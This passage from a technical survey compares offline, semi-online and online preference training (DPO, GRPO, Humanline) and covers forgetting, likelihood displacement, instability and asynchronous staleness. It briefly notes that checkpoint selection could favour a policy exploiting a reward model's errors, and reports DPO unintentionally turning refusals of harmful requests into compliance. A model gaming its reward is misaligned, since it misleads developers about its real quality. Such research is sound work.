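| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, and the four runs with fresher samples gained between 9.8 and 11.5. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The four runs are too close to rank, because the published error estimates cover variation among the 50 sampled answers per problem but not variation between training runs.

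GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4 judged the answers to general instructions on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval, older GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, older GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
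| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 61.1 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 58.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 62.8 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 59.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 |

Refreshing the samples mattered more than choosing between the DPO and GRPO losses. On all seven measures in the two tables, the gap between offline and online DPO is roughly three to eight times the gap between online DPO and GRPO. GRPO did better than online DPO on AMC23 and on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, and worse on the other five measures.

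Training settings can affect results as much as the choice of loss. GRPO reached 58.1 on Math500 with groups of eight, but 55.7 with groups of four and 57.6 with groups of twelve. Verma and Ravindran found the opposite ranking, with DPO on stored pairs well ahead of GRPO, in experiments that ran GRPO with groups of two and four.

On AlpacaEval, offline DPO achieved 24 per cent of online DPO's gain with GPT-4o as the judge and 46 per cent with the older GPT-4.

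### Other differences between the runs

In the math experiments, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the samples, while the offline run kept it fixed. Some of the 5-point gap on Math500 could therefore come from updating the reference model. In the runs on general instructions, the reference model stayed fixed throughout and the gap was larger, so fresh samples can evidently produce a big gain without those updates.

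The offline and online runs on general instructions probably also differ in how many distinct pairs they trained on. With 1,000 prompts and 32 in each batch, a run of 1,500 updates goes through the prompts 48 times. The offline run presumably saw the same 1,000 pairs each time, while the online run could form up to 48,000 different ones. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the harm from repetition but doesn't add variety. An offline run with 48,000 prompts and one pair from each would be a fairer comparison, but we don't know how much of the 23-point gap it would close.

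They chose that checkpoint by its length-corrected score from Athene-RM-8B, the same reward model that scored the training responses. This would have favoured a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The benchmarks use other judges, which reduces this problem, but a high win rate doesn't establish general ability. The online DPO model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, far above the 43.5 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The larger model still led on Arena-Hard, by 56.4 to 50.4, and scored 67.2 on Math500, higher than any of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics.

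All the runs started from the same model and used the same learning rate. Tang and colleagues tuned their offline runs more than their online ones and still found an advantage for fresh samples, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Later results in this section suggest that the starting model may matter more.

### Stored pairs with a moving reference model

If updating the reference model helps, a developer could try it without refreshing the samples. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, did this with two changes to the usual losses:

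- Every $k$ updates, they copy the policy's weights into the reference model. They make the copy after computing the loss but before changing the weights, so with $k=1$ the reference model is always one update behind the policy.

- They clip each token's probability ratio between policy and reference model to the range from 0.22 to 4.48 before it enters the loss. A token outside the range contributes no gradient.

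For DPO, $k=1$ comes close to resetting the reference model before every update. Each pair therefore keeps nearly its full gradient weight, and the loss no longer penalises the total distance from the starting model. The short training runs in these experiments limited that distance, since 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 make about 310 updates.

Liu and colleagues justify the changes with prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people give extreme outcomes too much weight, so they might treat a 20 per cent chance of the top prize as if it were 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that training serves people best when the responses follow the distribution that a person would perceive the model to have. Fresh samples are closer to that distribution than stored ones, and the clipping in GRPO imitates part of the distortion. They acknowledge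 their assumption that a pattern found in bets also applies to text. Their experiments test the changes more than the explanation, because keeping the gradient weights from shrinking could improve the results even if prospect theory were irrelevant.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on prompts from UltraFeedback. KTO is a loss for training on single responses labelled good or bad.

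| Loss | Stored pairs | Stored pairs, Humanline | Refreshed pairs | Refreshed pairs, Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |
| KTO | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |

With the two changes, stored pairs did as well as refreshed ones under all three losses. The refreshed runs were semi-online, with new samples about every 32 updates. They also kept only the best and worst of eight responses, even for GRPO. DPO and GRPO therefore used the same information about each group, and they scored almost the same when trained on refreshed pairs.

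The stored pairs seem to be self-generated, because they came from a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy and the data matched at the start, so the 7 points DPO gained from refreshing probably reflect staleness that built up during training. Pairs from a different model, Gemma-2-9B, gave similar results, with 18.63 for plain DPO and 26.26 with Humanline.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from clipping. Without the reference update, the stored pairs did no better than in ordinary offline training. The interval mattered little up to $k=4$, but the win rate declined at longer intervals. Copying the weights after the update instead of before it, as an earlier method does, worked much worse.

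The plain and Humanline DPO runs on stored pairs used the same learning rate and $\beta$ (0.1). A smaller $\beta$ would also slow the fall in gradient weights, so an offline run with one would help show whether the moving reference model has any effect beyond that.

### When the Humanline recipe falls short

The choice of stored data made a large difference for Gemma-2-27B, whose win rate before training was 45.9 per cent. With pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO reached 48.6 per cent and its Humanline version 56.3. With pairs from Gemma-2-9B, they reached 56.6 and 67.5. Online DPO reached 66.5, so Humanline closed the gap with the Gemma-2-9B pairs but remained about 10 points behind with the Llama pairs.

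Even the better result depends on correcting win rates for length. Without that correction, online DPO had a win rate of 74.2, compared with 61.4 for the best Humanline run on stored pairs.

The probability that the starting model assigns to stored pairs partly predicts whether they are good enough. In the least likely quarter of the data, the average log-probability per token ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.36 to 0.70. DPO on this quarter gave significantly worse results than DPO on the rest, which fits Tang and colleagues' observation that pairs close to the starting model are more useful.

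Liu and colleagues tested semi-online GRPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues left out, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems. They compared sampling at every update with sampling 64 times as much data every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with the older samples. Humanline GRPO caught up with fully online GRPO within 1,000 updates, and after 1,600 both had an accuracy of 59.3 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 2 points. Humanline GRPO needed a reference update every 12 to 24 steps, because training collapsed when the reference was updated at every step ($k=1$).

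DPO's performance did not drop at $s=100$ in the earlier mathematics comparison. GRPO may therefore be more sensitive to old samples than DPO, although the models differed in size and the DPO run also had a moving reference model.

### Models that learned more from other models' responses

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been through extensive post-training, so its own samples included plenty of good answers. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared its predecessor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two weaker starting models. Zephyr has 7 billion parameters and had been through only ordinary fine-tuning, and Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters.

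Each model went through two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written, or from the model itself. PairRM, a preference model, labelled all the pairs. Sun and colleagues call the model's own pairs on-policy, but they appear to sample them once per round, which makes this iterative DPO. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

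| Pairs in the two rounds | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' pairs, one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own pairs, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models', then other models' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then other models' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

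Llama did best when it trained on its own pairs in both rounds. That sequence was the worst of the four for Zephyr, which did 14 points better when it trained on other models' pairs first and then on its own. Phi-2 seemed to do best with other models' pairs in both rounds, but win rates near 5 per cent have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its differences are hard to separate from noise. Pythia-6.9B's win rates stayed below 3 per cent, which makes its results even less informative. The evidence in favour of other models' pairs is somewhat stronger for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reached 9.3 per cent after two rounds on them and 5.8 per cent after two rounds on its own.

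Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model hasn't yet learned what good responses look like and needs varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already find good responses and benefits more from high-quality examples.

They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training the initial Zephyr model on the Llama pairs raised its win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, more UltraFeedback training added 3.0, and Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5. Zephyr probably did not write better responses than Llama, which had a higher win rate, so closeness to the current policy probably helped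 as well as quality.

To decide which data to use, Sun and colleagues compare two of the model's own responses with two stored ones on each prompt. The score is the share of comparisons in which the preference model favours the model's own responses. If it is above 0.5, the model is in the later stage and should train on its own responses. (The published formula inverts the ratio, but the reported values fit this reading.) The starting scores were 0.62 for Llama, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, and the rule's recommendations matched the results. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Its score was then 0.58, above the threshold, but training on its own pairs again gained only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for other models' pairs.

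The rule measures only which responses win, so it doesn't measure diversity. For an untrained Zephyr, it would probably have favoured the Llama pairs over Zephyr's own, since Llama writes better responses. But the two datasets gave almost the same result, 13.5 and 13.7 per cent. Checking the rule before sampling takes little compute, but a short trial run on each dataset would be more reliable.

The pattern also appeared with SLiC-HF, another preference loss, though less clearly. Zephyr's two options tied in one comparison, and Llama collapsed when trained with the sequence that had worked well with DPO.

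These results show that fresh samples are less of an advantage when the model is weak. A weak model can score its own responses for many rounds without producing one worth imitating. Other models' responses can provide good examples, after which the model's own samples become useful.

### Effects on other abilities

Benchmarks for the trained task can miss losses on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They compared GRPO, with right/wrong scores and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning on stored answers. They trained dozens of models so that one lucky setting would not decide the result, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the trained task and the unrelated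 benchmarks.

GRPO left the other abilities nearly unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but weakened those abilities much more, especially in mathematics. Across all these models, forgetting was closely related to the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. A simple curve relating forgetting to this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting for language models, and 96 per cent in a small image-classification task where training could run to completion.

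An example shows why fresh samples keep the divergence small. Suppose a prompt has three right answers, which the model gives with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model is wrong the other half of the time. Keeping only the right answers raises their probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting model is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which is the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. A model that learns to copy a stored dataset containing only the rarest right answer is no more accurate, but its divergence is $\ln 20$, about 3.0.

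Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right/wrong scores converges to the closest fully correct policy, under conditions that a neural network meets only approximately. The proof averages the divergence over the trained model's responses, as in the example. Averaging over the starting model's responses instead predicts forgetting best, but in the image task both versions predicted it well.

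Ordinary fine-tuning differs from GRPO in where its answers come from and in never using wrong answers. A separate group, Lai and colleagues, had credited the wrong answers with protecting old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences with four methods on the science questions:

| Source of responses | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
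| Stored responses from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and fine-tunes it on the correct ones. It preserved other abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning. At the same accuracy, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which both use fresh samples, also stayed much closer to the starting model. The large difference therefore came from on-policy sampling, and training on wrong answers added little.

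The experiment did not test stored pairs that the policy had generated itself. SimPO's chosen responses came from the fine-tuning data and its rejected ones from an external model, and both were collected before training. SimPO also has no reference model to restrain the policy. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow the closest correct distribution from the example, at least at the start of training, so DPO on pairs built from them might cause less forgetting than SimPO did here.

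Training on old data isn't harmful in itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses from one already trained with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model matched the other's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. In the image task, they calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

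Fresh samples don't always protect other abilities. After online DPO on general instructions, the Llama model of Lanchantin and colleagues fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent on Math500 and from 23.7 to 15.0 on AMC23. After online DPO on mathematics, by contrast, its AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 to 36.2. The scorer may explain the difference. With a verifier, a prompt stops changing the policy once every answer is right, whereas a reward model's score can nearly always rise further, so the policy keeps changing. This would fit the link between divergence and forgetting, but the paper doesn't report the divergence.

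Mixing the two tasks in each batch avoided the damage, and the model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. When it trained on one task after the other, the results depended on the order. Its Math500 score was 54.7 when mathematics came last and 33.3 when general instructions did. All these runs used fresh samples, so they don't show whether stored pairs would have done more damage.

### The comparisons side by side

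The largest model trained in these four studies is Gemma-2-27B, and none of them measured refusals of harmful requests or performance on long agent tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents, because the model could keep learning while long episodes finish, but they didn't try it. The nearest evidence on safety is Xu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B, in which new samples brought the share of safe answers close to 100 per cent without making the answers more helpful.

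In the table, "start" is the score before training. AlpacaEval scores can't be compared between studies, because the judges and training data differ.

| Study | Model | Task | Sample age | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math500 | Offline; $s=100$; $s=1$ | DPO | 53.7; 58.9; 58.7 (start 47.4) |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math500 | $s=1$ | GRPO | 58.1 |
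| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Offline; $s=10$; $s=1$ | DPO | 39.4; 61.1; 62.8 (start 32.0) |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | $s=1$ | GRPO | 59.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Offline; $s\approx32$ | DPO | 18.1; 25.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Offline | Humanline DPO | 24.8 |
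| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | $s=1$ | GRPO | 59.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | $s=64$ | Humanline GRPO | 59.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Two rounds: other models' pairs; own pairs | DPO | 27.8; 44.5 (start 24.6) |
| Sun and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Two rounds: other models' pairs; own pairs; other models' then own | DPO | 23.8; 19.2; 33.3 (start 8.1) |
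| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Science questions | On-policy | GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce | Little forgetting |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Science questions | Offline, from other sources | Fine-tuning, SimPO | More forgetting at equal accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Offline; three refreshed rounds | DPO | 41.3; 45.4 (start 32.0) |
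| Tang and colleagues | Up to 11 billion parameters | Summaries and dialogue | Offline; online | IPO | Higher peak online on all four datasets |
| Verma and Ravindran | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Offline | DPO | 56.2 (start 49.1) |
| Verma and Ravindran | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | On-policy, groups of 2; groups of 4 | GRPO | 51.6; 53.2 |

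## How training becomes unstable

Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and the scores in the tables above come from the settings and checkpoints that did not diverge. Offline training on pairs can fail less visibly, because the loss may keep falling while the model's own answers get worse.

### A wider margin and a less likely answer

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-ratios widens, even if both responses become less probable. Suppose a model starts with a log-probability of −100 for a 200-token chosen response and −110 for a 200-token rejected one. Training lowers the first to −110 and the second to −150. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin grows from 0 to 3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, but the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less probable. This is easy to overlook at the token level because the geometric mean of its token probabilities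 only drops from 0.61 to 0.58.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest test, models indicated with a single token whether they agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

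| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen token | Answers with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

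When the two answers were opposites, the probability moved to harmless variants such as "yes" without a capital, but when they were near-synonyms, it often moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state with a vector for that token. In this example, the first coordinate represents agreement and the second represents emphasis, so Yes is (1, 0), No is (−1, 0) and Never is (−1.5, 1). Training on a pair that prefers No to Never moves the internal state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is (0.5, −1). This reduces emphasis but also moves the state slightly towards agreement, because Never is a stronger denial than No.

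| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.13 | under 0.001 | 0.87 |

The odds of No over Never rise throughout, so the DPO loss keeps falling. The example holds the token vectors fixed, but real training also changes them, which partly restores the chosen token's probability.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

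$$H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The chosen responses gained probability at the low end of the ranking and lost more of it as the score rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

Pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high, because the internal states of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product. Selecting pairs to favour shorter responses may therefore increase displacement. Ge and colleagues penalised long reasoning, which could be one reason their tool-calling model lost so much accuracy without an NLL term.

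### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse harmful requests more often. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ranked refusals above other responses, and used the PairRM preference model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set, although the researchers had never ranked a compliant response above a refusal.

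The models already refused most prompts, so both responses were refusals for over 70 per cent of prompts. If Llama's sampled responses had the same 74.4 per cent refusal rate, at most 9 per cent of its pairs could have contained one refusal and one answer. The rest paired two similar responses, much like No and Never. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

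Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, which works like an NLL term, also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

The model generated these pairs itself, so sampling from the model did not prevent displacement here. A set of human-labeled pairs from other models caused no displacement. Requiring a minimum score gap would remove many pairs of near-identical refusals, although two refusals could still pass if the scorer rated one much higher for its wording.

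### Pressure on unlikely responses

Lowering the probability of an unlikely response can also lower the probability of good ones. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step lowers the log-probability of the last. The step raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the most likely token rises most. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.89, 0.055, 0.049 and 0.002. The last token's probability was only 0.01 to begin with, so most of the first token's gain came from the two middle tokens.

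This is called the squeezing effect. In DPO, the push on the chosen response cancels the effect while the two responses have the same preceding text, but not after their texts diverge. If the model's internal states for the two texts are similar, the effect can then lower the probability of the chosen response too.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model. Their gradient can stay large even when the loss is small. The DPO weight doesn't screen out these responses at the start of training, because it depends on how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not on the probability itself. This may add to the harm from using the worst response in a large group as the rejected one.

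When training uses fresh samples, a token with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in a hundred draws, so training rarely pushes it down, whereas a stored pair can push it down on every pass. On-policy methods can still have some of this problem, since GRPO also lowers the probability of some responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before an update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and recommends an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions.

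### When the NLL term helps

A negative log-likelihood (NLL) term acts directly on the symptom, and Leng and colleagues found it critical. The table shows Gemma 3 4B's average over 13 benchmarks after the last offline update, with $\beta=2$, compared with 27.9 before training.

| Loss | Without NLL | With NLL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| Margin | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| MPO | 15.6 | 30.3 |
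| All-pairs | 17.5 | 30.2 |

Without the NLL term, the model trained with the margin loss solved 2.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems, down from 35.6 per cent before training. On Olmo 7B, the log-ratio of the chosen responses dropped sharply under all four group losses, and the NLL term prevented most of the drop. A larger $\beta$ might have prevented some of the damage, but Leng and colleagues report no Gemma runs without the term above $\beta=2$, the lowest value they tried with it.

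In the online experiment, the term added between 0.7 points (with all-pairs) and 3.2 points (with softmax). These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so a later collapse would not show up in them.

Lanchantin and colleagues added the same kind of term to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit in validation reward or entropy. They say this is because the probability of their chosen responses hadn't fallen much in the first place. The two results are compatible if the term helps mainly when chosen responses are losing probability.

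We don't know which difference between the experiments kept those probabilities up, because no experiment tests the differences one at a time. Lanchantin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and refreshed the reference model along with the samples. Leng and colleagues started from a base model, split each batch of 512 into smaller batches of 64, and generated responses while training was still running. A developer can track the average log-probability of the chosen responses and add the term if that average drops steeply. If the term averages over tokens, it also raises the probability of short responses more than that of long ones.

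Some decline is normal, however. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. If a developer samples two responses per prompt from that model and labels one chosen and the other rejected, a rise of 5 in the chosen average therefore requires a fall of at least 5 in the rejected average. This limit holds on average over new samples, but a model can exceed it on pairs it has memorised. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen responses, so the chosen average alone should behave like the negative divergence. Win rates in their runs rose as this average first fell, then declined as it fell further.

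### Too much training on fixed pairs

In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs produced their best summaries within the first quarter of an epoch and got worse after that.

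The decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorisation of repeated pairs can't have caused it. Repetition adds overfitting, in which the model learns details of particular pairs that don't carry over to new prompts. The margin then keeps growing on the training pairs but stalls or shrinks on held-out ones. Fewer passes or more prompts reduce overfitting, but the early decline requires a stronger penalty or an earlier stop.

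The win rates roughly followed a curve that earlier researchers had fitted to reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more firmly than this particular formula.

Larger models declined less, as did models trained with IPO. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost at once, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO's loss, unlike DPO's, sets a finite target for the log-ratio gap. A length penalty changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline, so longer summaries were not the only problem.

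The training loss gave little warning of instability. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. For IPO, the share of pairs ranked correctly was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

A low offline loss is therefore no evidence of good generations, because it measures only stored responses. In the example with log-probabilities of −110 and −150, the loss was only 0.05, although the model had become far less likely to write the chosen response. In a small synthetic task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The loss on held-out pairs can reveal memorisation, but it too is computed only on stored responses. A better check is to sample new responses several times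 within the first epoch and score them with a judge that was not used to label the pairs.

### Entropy and length collapse

Models trained on fresh samples can lose variety. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, average entropy fell substantially under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, while response length stayed stable. Entropy did not fall in their offline run, but they measured it on the training responses, which in that run came from the starting model, so the offline policy might have been losing variety without this measurement showing it.

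Lower entropy can simply mean that the model puts more probability on correct answers. But it hurts training when the model settles on one approach to problems it still gets wrong, because all the responses in a group then fail, leaving no contrast for DPO or GRPO to train on.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy to DPO at four strengths between 0.0001 and 0.0005, but found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout training. The chat runs lost less entropy, perhaps because a reward model can still rank responses when a verifier would give them all the same score.

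Response length can also collapse. In the mathematics runs, keeping the reference model fixed and training faster each made online DPO more likely to drift towards very short answers. Validation reward fell along with length. Early in a run that later collapsed, short responses were correct more often than long ones, so training on the preference pairs could push the model towards shorter answers as well as correct ones.

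DPO may make this worse because it uses the probability of the whole response. Lowering every token's probability by 1 per cent reduces the log-probability of a 1,000-token rejected response by about 10, while raising every token's probability by 1 per cent increases that of a 200-token chosen response by only about 2. Most of the margin can then come from making long rejected responses less likely.

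Refreshing the reference model together with the sampling model reduced the risk, and in stable runs the responses gradually became longer. It isn't obvious why refreshing it helps, since a fixed reference model should hold the policy closer to its starting lengths.

### Optimiser settings and refresh intervals

Much of the sudden divergence in these DPO runs seems to come from Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. For a steady gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$, the step is roughly

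$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

With the common setting $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces 99 per cent of a full step. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the same gradient produces about 1 per cent, while a gradient of 0.01 still produces 99 per cent.

DPO's gradients shrink as the model separates the responses in each pair. With a small $\epsilon$, Adam scales these small gradients back up to nearly full-sized steps, even if they are mostly noise. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ reduced the collapses, and they used $10^{-4}$ for mathematics. A larger $\epsilon$ also slows learning, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can make up for that.

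The interval between refreshes can also destabilise training. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked well for mathematics, but Lanchantin and colleagues found it too unstable for chat with their settings there. This doesn't show that chat needs fresher samples, because several other things differed:

| | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Adam $\epsilon$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
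| Gradient limit | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference model in semi-online and online DPO | refreshed | fixed |
| Prompts available | about 257,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts used in 100 updates | 6,400 | 3,200 |

At $s=100$, the chat run would have trained on each response about three times before replacing it, while the mathematics run might not have used any response twice. The small number of prompts, the weaker penalty or the low $\epsilon$ could each explain the instability. Running chat with the mathematics settings and more prompts would help show whether these factors or the task itself caused it.

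### Length normalisation in GRPO

The original GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which biases training in two ways. If two correct responses each have an advantage of +1, each token has a weight of 0.005 in a 200-token response and 0.00125 in an 800-token one, so training favours short correct answers. When the advantage is −1, the same division reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. A growing length gap between correct and wrong responses would be a sign of this bias.

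Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable when it divided by response length, and left the division out. But without it, an 8,000-token response contributes as many token terms as forty 200-token responses, so a few very long answers can dominate a batch.

### Stale samples in asynchronous training

Many systems generate responses and train at the same time, so processors don't sit idle while the longest response finishes. The policy may have changed by the time a response reaches the trainer. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines this delay as the number of updates between the weights that generated a group and the weights being trained on it.

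*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay that builds up while a response is being generated from the delay while the finished response waits for the trainer. Its tests on mathematics used only responses that were at most $k$ updates old. Higher values of $k$ slowed early learning, most clearly at $k=8$.

A strict limit on how many updates old a response can be may introduce a length bias. If the trainer makes an update every 30 seconds and a long response takes four minutes, the response is eight updates old when it finishes. A limit of four updates would discard every response of that length, including correct ones. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* warns that timeouts and limits on delay can favour short responses in this way.

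Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* why a limit on age is not enough by itself. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using ordinary GRPO, varying the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes. The highest stable learning rate fell roughly in proportion to $1/S$. For example, a model that was just stable at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with a refresh every 8 updates would need a rate of about $1\times10^{-6}$ with a refresh every 32.

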